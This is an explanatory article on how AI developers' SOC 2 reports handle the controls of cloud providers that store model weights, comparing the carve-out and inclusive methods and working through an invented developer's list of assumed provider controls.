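# Cloud providers in AI companies' SOC 2 reports: the carve-out and inclusive methods

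## What a SOC 2 report covers and where the cloud provider comes in

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on the controls a company uses to protect the systems it runs for its customers. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and a control is any rule, setting or routine that lowers a risk, such as a locked door, a second engineer's approval before new code goes live, or a quarterly check of who holds administrator rights. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issues the professional standards for this work, and its page *System and Organization Controls* presents SOC 2 as part of a suite of services that certified public accountants (CPAs) may provide. Customers ask for the report because they cannot send their own inspectors to every supplier that holds their data.

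Companies that sell access to AI models are suppliers of this kind. Many of them rent most of the computers they use from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud providers, known as hyperscalers. A developer's most valuable asset, the trained model, is then stored in a building that someone else owns, so anyone who wants to know how well it is protected has to find out whose controls the accountant examined.

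In *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, Zeltser traces SOC 2 to SAS 70, a standard that the AICPA issued in 1992 for controls that could affect customers' financial statements. Buyers came to treat a SAS 70 report as proof of security, although the supplier chose which controls it covered. From 2010 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with SOC 1 for financial controls, SOC 2 for security and related matters, and SOC 3 as a public summary of SOC 2. SOC 2 brought a fixed list of criteria and a written statement for which management is responsible, but Zeltser points out that the audited company still sets the boundary of the system and picks the auditor. If an AI developer's report covers its chat product but not its training cluster, the report may be sound and still have no bearing on the copies of the model in that cluster.

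### Who writes it, who signs it and who may read it

A full SOC 2 report has three parts. In the system description, management describes the system and its boundaries. In the management assertion, management claims in writing that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria. The service auditor, an independent CPA firm, examines the controls and writes the third part, which contains its signed opinion on management's claims. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement on the US Department of Labor's website, compares these parts with those of SOC 1 and SOC for Cybersecurity reports.

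Management is responsible for what the company claims about itself, and the auditor gives an opinion on those claims. In practice, according to the audit firm Linford & Co, the service auditor often drafts the description and the company then reviews it, which leaves the auditor evaluating a text it helped write.

How much a reader can trust the auditor's signature depends on the firm that signed. Zeltser observes that auditors who work quickly and keep clients satisfied win repeat business, but their audits lose some rigor. The AICPA says in a posted notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services. It promises to act against members if the auditors involved broke professional standards, lacked a license or did not take part in peer review, in which accountants check one another's firms.

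A Type 1 SOC 2 report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. Suppose a developer has a rule that an engineer who leaves the company loses access to the model within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the rule exists and would work if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would typically also sample the engineers who left during the period and check when each account was closed.

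A Type 1 report suits a new system, which has little history to test. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud to customers in January 2026. On its page *SOC*, AWS describes that cloud's SOC 2 report as covering the design and implementation of controls, and doesn't mention their operation over time. This suggests a Type 1 report. For its main cloud, AWS issues SOC 2 reports that each cover twelve months.

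The auditor restricts a SOC 2 report to the company itself and to parties who understand the system, how it interacts with customers and suppliers, and the risks to it. Customers, prospective customers, business partners, their accountants and regulators can qualify. AWS requires customers to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they can open its SOC 2 report.

The public gets the SOC 3 report, which gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls worked but leaves out the detailed list of tests and results. Google Cloud states on its page *SOC 3* that its SOC 3 report has the same scope as the related SOC 2 report. Readers can learn which services the auditor covered and what the auditor concluded, but they can't check how the auditor reached that conclusion. If two tests out of a hundred failed and the auditor judged them minor, the failures would appear in the SOC 2 report but most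 likely not in the SOC 3 report.

### The criteria, and the company's own promises

The auditor judges the controls against the trust services criteria, which the AICPA sorts into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely, accurately and on time), confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report includes security, and management chooses which of the others to add, according to the accounting firm Baker Tilly.

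The security criteria are numbered CC1.1 to CC9.2. The early ones cover how a company is run in general, such as the integrity of its managers, board oversight and risk assessment. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) takes these from a general framework for internal control and adds criteria on access to systems and buildings, operations, software changes and risks from vendors. Each criterion has "points of focus", which are examples of what a good control might address. A company may adapt them, and the auditor need not check that it has addressed each one. When the AICPA last revised the document, in 2022, it changed these points but not the criteria. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) nonetheless warned companies that they might have to change their controls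 and disclosures.

The level of protection that the criteria require depends on the company's objectives. Many of the criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", and the AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the company's commitments to its customers and the system requirements that follow from them. Management makes these commitments in contracts, service level agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice. Criterion CC6.4, for example, requires the company to limit physical access to data centers and backup media to authorized people, to the degree that its commitments to customers demand, so two companies can meet it with very different levels of physical security.

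A customer who sends documents to an AI model wants the developer to promise to protect them. The SOC 2 criteria don't require the developer to promise that customer anything about the model itself, which a thief could copy without touching anyone's documents. But the AICPA's security category extends to the theft of information and system resources, and its confidentiality category can cover trade secrets and intellectual property, so an auditor may well test controls over the model. Whether that happens depends on what the developer has promised and where it has drawn the system boundary. An outsider who has seen neither the promises nor the boundary description can only guess.

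The AICPA is rewriting the criteria. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027 and proposes to apply the new version to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. The draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and training data management, among others. Umesh's list does not include model theft. The criteria for writing the system description are in a separate document. According to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026), the AICPA opened a consultation on those as well in November 2026.

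### One copy of the weights on rented machines

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which the developer produces through training. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who copies these files can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's permission or safeguards. Protecting a model from theft therefore largely means protecting every copy of these files.

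On a rented system, the developer and the cloud provider each control part of that protection, a division that providers call the shared responsibility model. The division described here is the usual one for rented virtual machines, though a contract can change it.

The copy begins as a set of files in the provider's storage service. The developer decides which accounts may read the files and from which networks, and whether the service logs each access. The provider runs the storage software, owns the disks and destroys them when they wear out.

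The storage service encrypts the files, and a key service holds the key. The developer can usually create its own key there and decide which accounts may use it. The provider operates the key service and the tamper-resistant hardware underneath. Some developers keep the key outside the provider's systems, which lets them cut off access. The provider's machines still need the decrypted weights to run the model, so the later steps don't change.

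To answer a customer's question, the developer starts a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer, and loads the model's weights into it. The developer controls the inside of this machine, where it installs the operating system, applies patches, and chooses who can log in. The virtual machine runs on a host, a physical computer with software that divides it among the cloud provider's customers and keeps them apart. The provider's engineers maintain the host, and someone with full control of it could in principle access the virtual machines on it.

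The weights then move into the memory of an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic that models need. They are usually unencrypted there because the chip has to compute with them. Confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in use and lets a remote party check which code is running, reduces this exposure. The developer controls the program that loads the weights, while the provider controls the physical chip, the host it plugs into and usually the chip's firmware.

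**Building.** Fences, guards, cameras, door locks and the vetting of technicians are all the provider's. The developer will normally never see the room.

The developer is responsible for even less if it buys a managed service, where the provider also runs the operating system and sometimes the software that serves the model.

Public documents cover these layers unevenly. Google Cloud's list of services in scope for its SOC 3 report includes storage, key management, tamper-resistant key hardware and virtual machines, and does not name any accelerators. This is probably because customers rent accelerators as attachments to virtual machines, but the list alone does not show whether the auditors tested any controls specific to those chips.

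If an AI developer allows twelve accounts to read its model weights, its auditor can test that there are twelve and that each has a reason for access. But the cloud provider controls the locks on the building and the software on the host, and employs the staff who look after both.

### The same company in two roles

The accounting profession has names for the parties, and a cloud provider has a different one depending on whose report is in hand.

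| Role | Meaning | In the developer's report | In the cloud provider's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service organization | The company whose controls the report covers | The AI developer | The cloud provider |
| Subservice organization | A supplier whose controls are needed, together with the service organization's own, to keep the commitments to customers | The cloud provider | Any supplier on which the provider depends in this way |
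| Service auditor | The CPA firm that examines the controls and signs the opinion | The firm the developer hires | The firm the provider hires |
| User entity | A customer that relies on the report | For example, a bank that sends documents to the model | The AI developer, among many others |

AWS names Ernst & Young as its service auditor, and Google Cloud names Ernst & Young and Coalfire. The developer's auditor may be a different firm with no right to enter the provider's data centers.

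Only some of a developer's suppliers are subservice organizations. The accounting firm KSM calls the AICPA's wording of the test very subjective, and the company that runs the developer's help desk could be a debatable case. There is little doubt about a cloud provider that holds the model weights. If the developer has committed to protecting data in the provider's data center, criterion CC6.4, which covers physical access, applies to the developer. The developer has no guards or locks there, so only the provider's controls can satisfy the criterion.

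Under SOC 2, management can either include the provider's controls in its own report (the inclusive method) or leave them out and name the provider (the carve-out method). The AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity examination, which covers how a whole organization manages cyber risk, does not offer this choice. In that examination, management is responsible for every control in the program, including those that a third party performs, and must describe them all.

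## Choosing to exclude or include the provider's controls

Before writing the system description, an AI developer's management decides whether each supplier is a subservice organization or only a vendor, and chooses between the carve-out and inclusive methods for each subservice organization.

The AICPA publishes its rules in several documents. Its attestation standards govern engagements in which an accountant reports on a claim that someone else is responsible for. Its *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2025) are the benchmarks for writing and judging a system description, and readers need a free account to open them. Auditors apply the standards to SOC 2 using its guide, *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), which costs $100 to $125.

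The AICPA defined both methods in an interpretation of SAS 70 that it issued in 1995 and revised in 1997 and 2002. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, publishes that wording freely online in *AU Section 9324 Service Organizations* and has a current version, *AI 18*. The interpretation concerns financial audits and predates SOC 2, but audit firms still describe the two methods in much the same way.

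### Subservice organization or vendor

According to Linford & Co, a supplier is an ordinary vendor, rather than a subservice organization, as long as the company does not rely on the supplier's controls to meet the trust services criteria for its commitments to customers. The attestation standard for financial controls, which HBS's *SOC Reporting Controls of Subservice Organization* reproduces, has a narrower definition that requires the supplier's services to be relevant to customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 uses the trust services criteria instead of financial reporting.

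A practical way to apply the test is to assume that the supplier's controls have failed and ask whether the company's own controls would still be enough to meet a particular commitment. For example, a developer might promise business customers that only authorized people can access their documents, and also include its model weights in the system boundary.

**Cloud host.** The host is a subservice organization because the developer's login rules would not protect the documents or the weights if the host's software let one tenant read another tenant's memory. Published reports outside AI also classify cloud hosts this way. For example, ANS (2024), a British managed IT company, names Microsoft Azure as its subservice organization for cloud hosting in a Type 2 SOC 2 report on its managed service.

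**Identity service.** Many companies pay an outside firm to check passwords and second factors when staff log in, while the developer decides who has an account. If engineers use this service to reach the cloud account that stores the weights, a flaw in it could let an intruder log in as an engineer. Under the test, the identity firm is a subservice organization. The developer might reduce its reliance on the firm by requiring a separate approval, outside the identity service, before anyone reads the weights. It could then argue that the firm is only a vendor, though careful auditors might disagree about that.

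A payroll firm holds the salaries and bank details of the developer's staff. If its controls failed, employees would suffer but customers' documents would be as safe as before, so the firm is a vendor rather than a subservice organization. That classification could change if the developer uses payroll records to decide when to close accounts. If nobody at the developer independently checks the list of departing staff, a late entry at the payroll firm leaves a former engineer with access to the model weights.

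The test's result depends on what the company has promised, so a reader can repeat it only if the report states those promises clearly. EY reported that the AICPA's 2022 guidance asks for enough detail about the principal commitments, and that pointing readers to descriptions published elsewhere is often insufficient.

A supplier classed as a vendor still matters to the audit, because criterion CC9.2 requires the developer to assess and manage the risks its vendors bring. The auditor looks at how the developer selects and reviews the payroll firm, but the description does not need to explain the firm's part in meeting the criteria.

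Mistakes in this first decision can take a lot of work to correct. Fieldguide's *Subservice Organizations*, a guide from a company that sells software to audit firms, describes an audit team that discovers two weeks into testing that its client's payroll software runs on a large cloud provider missing from the system description. Someone then has to rewrite the description and obtain the provider's SOC report, along with a bridge letter (an unaudited letter from the provider's management covering the time since the last report period ended).

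A company might also deliberately leave out a supplier to make its system look simpler. In its SAS 70 interpretation, the AICPA warns that if the supplier's work is significant and the company does not disclose it, the auditor may need to issue a qualified opinion, which accepts the description with a stated exception, or an adverse opinion, which rejects it.

### Leaving the provider's controls out

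If the developer keeps its weights on Azure and chooses the carve-out method, its description still has to explain what Azure does. Under the SAS 70 interpretation, the description should include enough detail for a customer's auditor to understand how much the service depends on the supplier, and should state that it omits the supplier's controls. The developer might write that Azure provides the storage, key management and virtual machines that hold the weights, and that the description leaves out Azure's controls over them.

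The developer then lists the kinds of controls it assumes Azure has in place, such as limits on who may enter a data center. These are called complementary subservice organization controls (CSOCs).

Under SAS 70, the company did not ordinarily have to name the supplier. A customer who wants to read the supplier's own SOC 2 report needs the name, and ANS gives it.

The service auditor tests the controls that the developer operates, but it does not inspect a data center or ask Microsoft for its records. According to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, however, the auditor does have to determine whether the developer has appropriate controls for monitoring the supplier.

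Microsoft does not sign anything for this examination and does not need to know about it. The developer can obtain Azure's SOC 2 report as any other customer would.

The auditor states the exclusion in its opinion. The AICPA's sample wording from the SAS 70 period concerns a trust company that used an outside firm for all its computer processing: "Our examination did not extend to controls of the computer processing service organization." In a current SOC 2 opinion, the auditor also concludes that the developer's controls meet the criteria provided that the supplier's assumed controls are in place and working. The AICPA's guide includes a model, *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*, for a company with an excluded supplier and complementary controls at both the supplier and the company's customers.

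Because of this condition, the auditor could give the developer a clean opinion for a year in which Azure's door locks failed, as long as the developer's own controls worked, including its checks on Azure.

### Bringing the provider's controls in

Under the inclusive method, the developer's report would also cover Azure's relevant controls. The developer would have to coordinate with Microsoft to write the description, and the SAS 70 interpretation requires it to show clearly which company operates which control. The developer's rules on account access would appear alongside Microsoft's controls on badge readers, the destruction of old disks and engineers' access to host machines.

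Microsoft's management would have to vouch for its part of the text. According to Fieldguide, the auditor needs a written assertion and representations from the supplier, and access to it. The assertion appears in the report beside the developer's. The representations go to the auditor in a letter in which management confirms, for instance, that it has handed over the relevant records and disclosed any control failures it knows about.

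The auditor then needs evidence about the supplier's controls. The SAS 70 interpretation allows the auditor to work at the supplier or to test the service organization's controls over the supplier's activities. For data center security, the second option provides much less evidence. If the developer reviews a monthly list of people who entered the building, testing that review shows that somebody at the developer reads the list, but little about whether the list is complete.

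Under the inclusive method, according to Schneider Downs, the auditor assesses the design and operation of the supplier's controls and reports the test results in section four of the SOC report. Unified Compliance, which catalogs compliance requirements, cites an older edition of the AICPA's SOC 2 guide for the rule that the service organization should also evaluate the design of those controls.

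Under the inclusive method, the auditor's opinion covers both the developer and its cloud provider. In the AICPA's SAS 70 sample, the auditor names both the trust company and the computer processing firm and gives an opinion on the controls of each. If badge readers at an Azure site failed for a month and the auditor's tests caught it, customers would see the failure in the developer's report. A serious enough failure could lead the auditor to qualify its opinion on the developer's service.

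A company can apply different methods to different suppliers, according to Schneider Downs. For example, a developer could include the controls of a sister company that runs its training cluster and exclude Azure's.

### When the provider refuses

The inclusive method requires the provider's cooperation, but the provider has no duty to take part. In its SAS 70 interpretation, the AICPA notes that a supplier is generally not the auditor's client and tells auditors to determine whether they can obtain the evidence and letter of representations they would need.

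If the supplier refuses, the developer can still get a SOC 2 report, but only with the carve-out method. Schellman, an audit firm, advises companies to exclude a supplier when they cannot be sure of its full cooperation. The refusal alone does not give the auditor a reason to qualify its opinion, because the AICPA lets management choose either method. Fieldguide recommends confirming that the supplier will cooperate before drafting the description. If Microsoft withdrew its cooperation after the developer had written an inclusive description, the developer would have to remove Azure's controls, write CSOCs in their place and change its own assertion to match.

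A refusal by the developer's own management would be far more serious. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) commented on the AICPA's draft of SSAE 16, the standard that replaced SAS 70 for reports on financial controls. GAO noted that the draft would require auditors to withdraw, or to decline to give an opinion, whenever the audited company's management refused to supply a written assertion. An auditor can't include a supplier without a similar statement about the supplier's part.

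The carve-out method gives customers much less assurance if the supplier that refused has no SOC 2 report of its own. The developer then has to check the supplier another way. For SOC 1 reports, Schellman's *What SSAE No. 18 Means for the SOC 1 Reporting World* suggests detailed written questionnaires backed by documents, because conversations alone are weak evidence. A small host that won't admit an auditor may not answer a long questionnaire either. In that case, the developer has to either move its weights or accept having little evidence about the building they are in.

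### Why companies usually exclude hyperscalers

Cohen & Co's *4 Steps to Drafting Your Complementary Subservice Organization Controls Section* calls the inclusive method rare, and Schellman reports that most of its clients exclude their suppliers' controls because those suppliers already have SOC reports. Neither firm gives figures.

If a thousand of a hyperscaler's customers each wanted an inclusive report, the provider would have to receive a thousand audit teams, many of them wanting to inspect the same doors, disks and host software. Its management would have to agree on the wording of a thousand system descriptions and sign an assertion for each. It would also have to show more outsiders the details of its security, which is a risk. With one SOC 2 examination of its own, the provider can answer most of these customers' questions at once. This is inferred from how the two methods work,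 because contracts between AI developers and hyperscalers are mostly confidential.

The developer also has reasons to prefer the carve-out method, which requires only an existing report from the provider. An inclusive examination ties the developer's schedule to the provider's, and a control failure in a region the developer never uses could delay its report while the auditor works out whether the failure is relevant.

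The inclusive method is more practical when the supplier has a reason to cooperate. Cohen & Co gives two examples, sister companies and a supplier that serves mostly one customer. If an AI developer and its data center operator belong to the same group, the parent can instruct both to sign. If a small host has built a site for one developer, it has few other customers to consider, and the developer can make cooperation a condition of the lease. In both cases the supplier may have no SOC 2 report of its own, so including its controls would give customers evidence they could not get elsewhere.

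### The argument over exclusion

The argument for excluding the provider's controls is that the provider and its auditor are better placed to assess them. The older SOC 2 guide that Unified Compliance cites requires management to have a reasonable basis for its written assertion. A developer that has never seen the room where its weights are stored has no direct basis for a claim about the locks and could only repeat what the provider told it. With the carve-out method, each company's management makes claims about controls it operates, and the auditor it hires has access to the evidence. The provider's auditor also examines the data centers every year for all customers, and probably understands them better than a developer's auditor could after a short visit.

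Critics of the carve-out method can argue that the customer bought one service and received one set of promises, and that the developer chose the cloud provider, so the developer should answer for the provider's controls too. The AICPA takes this approach in SOC for Cybersecurity, where management is responsible for third parties' controls, according to the comparison on the U.S. Department of Labor's website. With a carve-out SOC 2 report, a customer who wants to assess all the controls has to get a second report from a company with which it may have no contract, and then check that the two reports fit together. The reports may cover different periods or services, or the developer may have assumed that the provider has a control that the provider's auditor never tested.

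Defenders of exclusion would reply that it limits the scope of the examination and doesn't change the developer's promises. If someone steals a customer's documents from an Azure data center, the developer's contract with that customer still applies. The auditor also checks how the developer monitors the provider, so a developer that ignored Azure's reports would risk a finding in its own report. The SOC for Cybersecurity rule that management must describe a provider's controls makes management responsible for the description, but it doesn't give the developer's auditor access to the provider's buildings.

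The critics' best answer is that, with a hyperscaler, that monitoring is likely to be mostly a review of the provider's SOC 2 report. If the provider's auditor did not test a control, that review will not give the developer evidence that the control works. Fieldguide adds that the carve-out method is not the easy option even for the company that chooses it, because the company has to map the assumed controls, review the supplier's report and chase bridge letters for every period.

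Under the AICPA's SAS 70 interpretation, the customer's auditor could cover controls left out of the report by contacting the supplier, asking for a service auditor to do the necessary work, or visiting the supplier and doing the work itself. That was plausible in the interpretation's own example, a bank trust department and its computer processing firm. But a hyperscaler is unlikely to let a bank's auditors in just because the bank's AI supplier rents machines there. Hyperscalers do, however, issue regular SOC reports, which many small processing firms of the 1990s probably did not have.

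Defenders of the carve-out method have the better argument on locks, guards and the destruction of disks. The provider's auditor tests these controls on behalf of all customers, so a second test by the developer's auditor would add little. The critics' argument is stronger where a provider does something for one developer alone, such as building a cluster to that developer's design, because an examination planned for all customers may not cover it. The inclusive method could help there, if the developer can negotiate it for the machines that hold the weights.

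### From SAS 70 to SSAE 18

The two methods are older than SOC 2. The AICPA defined them in an interpretation it added three years after issuing SAS 70, and its audit guide *Service Organizations* (2002) has a chapter on the subject. A sample report in that guide lists controls that customers should have in place, the forerunners of today's complementary user entity controls. The interpretation does not require a similar list of the controls a company assumes its supplier has.

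SSAE 16 made management's written assertion part of the examination and kept the carve-out method. Wiley's summary of the standard, *AT 801 Reporting on Controls at a Service Organization*, includes "carve-out method" and "complementary user entity controls" in its list of defined terms, but not "complementary subservice organization controls".

When SOC 2 was new, the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, explained that auditors performed it under a general standard, AT section 101, together with the trust services criteria. SSAE 16 did not cover SOC 2, although people often treat the two as one change.

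The AICPA added CSOCs to its standards with SSAE 18, which replaced most of SSAE 10 to 17 (AICPA, 2023) and applied to reports dated on or after 1 May 2017. Mondaq's *What Companies Need to Know About Moving to SSAE No. 18* lists complementary subservice controls among the changes. Accounting Today's *Recodifying SOC Reports* predicted that SOC 1 reports would look nearly the same as before, but highlighted an additional criterion on how a company describes its subservice organizations.

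These changes were written for SOC 1. For SOC 2, auditors work under the general sections of SSAE 18, which are AT-C section 105, on concepts common to all attestation engagements, and section 205, on examinations, as Linford & Co notes. The AICPA's 2018 description criteria set out what a company has to disclose about its suppliers, and the model report in the SOC 2 guide uses the term CSOCs. A developer that describes its SOC 2 report as "SSAE 18 compliant" has therefore named the auditor's standard without saying whether the report includes or excludes the cloud provider's controls.

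### The rules as of October 2026

The criteria in force are the 2017 trust services criteria with the 2022 points of focus, and the 2018 description criteria with the 2022 implementation guidance. In August 2026, *SOC 2 Updates* (2026), from the security consulting firm Tevora, still described the next version as speculation. The AICPA has since published a draft of new trust services criteria, but it may change the draft, so Tevora's advice not to rebuild controls based on predictions still makes sense. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* predicts that the AICPA will move to criteria written specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3, with a new structure and more on AI.

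The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is revising the attestation standards. It voted in February 2026 to seek comments (AICPA, 2026) and published drafts on 26 February and 25 March. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), the first draft revises sections 105 and 205, which auditors use for SOC 2. The second makes matching amendments to section 320, which they use for SOC 1. Comments closed on 30 June. The Wisconsin accountants' institute, WICPA, expected the board to adopt the changes in 2027 (*Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards*, 2026).

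If the board adopts the proposals as drafted, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029. The Journal of Accountancy attributes them mainly to demand for assurance on sustainability reports and other new subjects, and mentions no change to the choice between the carve-out and inclusive methods.

The description criteria matter more for a developer that excludes its cloud provider, because they set out what it has to disclose about that provider. The AICPA has proposed changes to these criteria too, but developers and their auditors continue to use the 2018 version until it adopts them.

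## Stating and monitoring the controls assumed at the provider

According to Schneider Downs, a developer that excludes its cloud provider's controls from its SOC 2 report must include in its system description a list of the controls it assumes the provider has, along with the controls it uses to monitor the provider.

### What a CSOC is

A complementary subservice organization control (CSOC) is a control that a company's management, when designing its system, assumed the provider would have in place. It must also be necessary, in combination with the company's controls, to give reasonable assurance (a high but not absolute level of confidence) that the company keeps its commitments to customers and meets its system requirements. BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* (2023) paraphrases that condition from DC 7, the seventh of the AICPA's nine description criteria. The word "necessary"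 keeps the list short by excluding controls that don't affect the company's commitments or requirements, such as the provider's controls over its own invoicing.

A CSOC is more general than the provider's actual control. For example, the developer's CSOC might read, "The provider limits entry to its data centers to authorized people." The provider's control might be that a site manager compares the list of badges with the staff roster every quarter and cancels any badge whose holder has left. The provider's own SOC 2 report describes that control and the results of testing it. The developer has to give only the type of control, and it may not be free to disclose more, because it probably read the provider's report under a non-disclosure agreement.

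A CSOC doesn't bind the provider. Any promise the provider has made about its doors is in its contract with the developer.

The developer's monitoring of the provider is one of the developer's own controls. If the developer's head of security reads the provider's report every year and follows up on the failures, the developer's auditor can test whether that happened. Under the carve-out method, the auditor does not test the provider's own controls, such as the locks on its data center doors.

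Complementary user entity controls (CUECs) are the customer's responsibility. For example, a bank that sends documents to the model has to close the accounts of departing staff, because the developer cannot know who has left. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains that a company must identify CUECs under both methods, but CSOCs only under the carve-out method.

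The developer is also the provider's customer, so it is responsible for some of the CUECs in the provider's report, typically including the permissions on its own storage. A developer can mistakenly list "the provider restricts who can read our files" as a CSOC when the provider's report leaves those permissions to customers, in which case each company has assigned the control to the other.

### A criterion that the provider meets is still relevant

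Under the AICPA's 2022 guide, a criterion remains relevant even if a third party operates every part of the system that serves it, according to the audit firm Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2*. A company that rents all its computers and has no data center should therefore not write "not applicable" beside criterion CC6.4, on physical access. It should describe how it meets the criterion through the third party.

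A company may still leave out a criterion that is irrelevant to its service, and BDO lists the relevance of criteria as a separate subject of disclosure, DC 8. For example, if a developer's report includes the privacy category but the developer receives personal information only from business customers, it might have grounds to call a criterion on collecting information from individuals irrelevant. It has no such grounds for CC6.4, which covers physical access, because the building that holds its weights still needs protection. Marking CC6.4 "not applicable" would suggest to a customer that no building matters, whereas a CSOC shows that another company's guards protect the weights and which report to ask for.

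Moss Adams also reports that, under the AICPA's test for vendors, a vendor's controls are probably not relevant to a company's SOC 2 report if the company's monitoring of them can provide reasonable assurance by itself. This clause suits a contractor that patches a developer's servers, provided the developer scans every server afterwards and would find a missing patch itself. A developer hosted on Azure still needs CSOCs even if it reads Azure's report every year, because reading about Microsoft's controls gives assurance only if those controls exist and operate.

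### Deriving the list for an invented developer

To list the controls it assumes at the provider, management identifies the part of each criterion that its own controls cannot achieve alone. It writes that part as a control it expects at the provider and includes the criterion's number. Moss Adams calls mapping controls to criteria good practice, though not a requirement. The number is especially useful for assumed controls because a customer can use it to find the matching tests in the provider's report.

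Fernhill is an invented AI developer that sells businesses access to one model. Its SOC 2 report covers security and confidentiality. Fernhill has promised customers that only authorized people can read the documents they send, and its system requirements allow only named staff and its own serving software to access the weights. It keeps one encrypted copy of the weights in a hyperscaler's storage service and the key in the same provider's key service. The inference cluster, twenty rented virtual machines with accelerators, fetches the file, decrypts it and answers customers' questions. Nine engineers can log in to the cluster, and three of them can also use the key.

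Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details* lists the criteria by number in tables. CC1 to CC5 cover how a company governs itself, assesses risk and checks its own work, and Fernhill has to do all of that no matter who owns the machines. The provider's part begins with CC6, which covers access.

CC6.4 leaves the most to the provider, because Fernhill has no control over the rooms where its weights are. Encryption helps protect the stored copy if someone steals a disk. But the cluster holds the weights unencrypted while it runs, and someone with physical access and the right equipment might be able to read them. Fernhill therefore needs the provider to control entry to the buildings that house the cluster as well as the storage.

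Under CC6.5, a company may stop protecting a disk or other physical asset only once nobody can recover its data and the company no longer needs it. Fernhill can delete its file and destroy the key, which makes leftover encrypted fragments useless. But if the serving software saves a decrypted copy on the disks inside the cluster's hosts to speed up restarts, Fernhill depends on the provider to wipe those disks before another customer gets them and to destroy them when they wear out.

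CC6.1 covers the security software and system design that protect information from unauthorized access. Fernhill sets the logins and firewall rules inside its virtual machines, but it cannot inspect or configure the host software that keeps customers apart. Accelerators need the same protection, because a chip that served another company in the morning may hold Fernhill's weights in the afternoon. If Fernhill rented whole hosts, it would not share a machine with other customers at the same time, but it would still depend on the provider to clear the hardware between customers.

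CC6.3 requires a company to give people only the access their roles need and to remove it when those roles change. Fernhill does this for its nine engineers but can't do it for the provider's engineers who log in to the hosts, and it has no list of them. EY notes that the AICPA's 2022 points of focus encourage companies to consider the accounts of contractors and vendors as well as employees, so a careful auditor is likely to ask Fernhill about the provider's engineers.

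Encryption keys also belong under CC6.1, and the two companies share the work of protecting them. Fernhill chooses the three engineers who may use the key, lets the cluster use it and reviews the log. The provider has to enforce those choices, keep the key inside its tamper-resistant hardware and stop its own staff from extracting it. If Fernhill moved the key to a system outside the provider, most of the controls in this entry would become Fernhill's own, but the entry on host access would stay.

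Fernhill tests and approves every change to its serving software, as CC8.1 requires. But the provider updates the host software and the firmware (the low-level code built into devices) on its own schedule, and a faulty or malicious update could compromise everything that runs on them. Fernhill needs the provider to test and approve those changes too. Fernhill should name accelerator firmware when it states this control, because a reader can't assume that "host software" includes it.

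Fernhill can log every read of the weights file, every use of the key and every login, and it can raise an alarm if a machine starts sending unusual amounts of data. But an intruder on the host could copy a virtual machine's memory without any of those logs recording it. CC7.2 requires monitoring for signs of an attack, so part of that monitoring has to happen at a level only the provider can see.

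If the provider finds an intruder, Fernhill can't change its keys or warn its customers until someone tells it. The last entry is therefore that the provider notifies Fernhill of incidents, under CC7.4, which covers incident response and communication. Fernhill should set a specific, enforceable deadline for that notice in its contract.

The finished list would look like this:

| Entry | Criterion | Control Fernhill assumes at the provider |
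|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical entry | CC6.4 | The provider limits entry to the data centers that house its storage and accelerator machines to authorized people, and removes access they no longer need. |
| 2. Destruction of media | CC6.5 | The provider erases storage media before giving them to another customer, and destroys them or makes them unreadable before disposal. |
| 3. Isolation between customers | CC6.1 | The provider prevents customers from reaching one another's data in memory, storage, networks and accelerators, and clears hardware between customers. |
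| 4. Provider staff's access to hosts | CC6.3 | The provider approves, limits and regularly reviews its staff's administrative access to hosts, and removes it when they leave or change roles. |
| 5. Encryption keys | CC6.1 | The provider keeps customers' keys in protected hardware, prevents its staff from extracting them and enforces the permissions that customers set. |
| 6. Changes to host software and firmware | CC8.1 | The provider tests and approves changes to host software and firmware, including accelerator firmware, and installs security patches promptly. |
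| 7. Monitoring | CC7.2 | The provider monitors hosts and the networks used to administer them for signs of attack, and investigates alerts. |
| 8. Notice of incidents | CC7.4 | The provider investigates security incidents and notifies affected customers within the time its contract sets. |

Several other criteria involve the host but don't need a new entry. The sixth and seventh entries largely cover CC6.8, on malicious software, and CC7.1, on new vulnerabilities, at the host, so Fernhill could add those criteria's numbers to the two rows. CC6.7 concerns data in transit. Fernhill encrypts the file before storing it and decrypts it only inside its own machines, so the provider's network never carries the weights in readable form.

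An auditor could reasonably put isolation under CC6.6, which covers threats from outside the system, or merge the third and fourth entries. The list also doesn't have to contain eight entries. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, lists two in its own report, and a company that holds nothing as valuable as a model may need fewer than eight.

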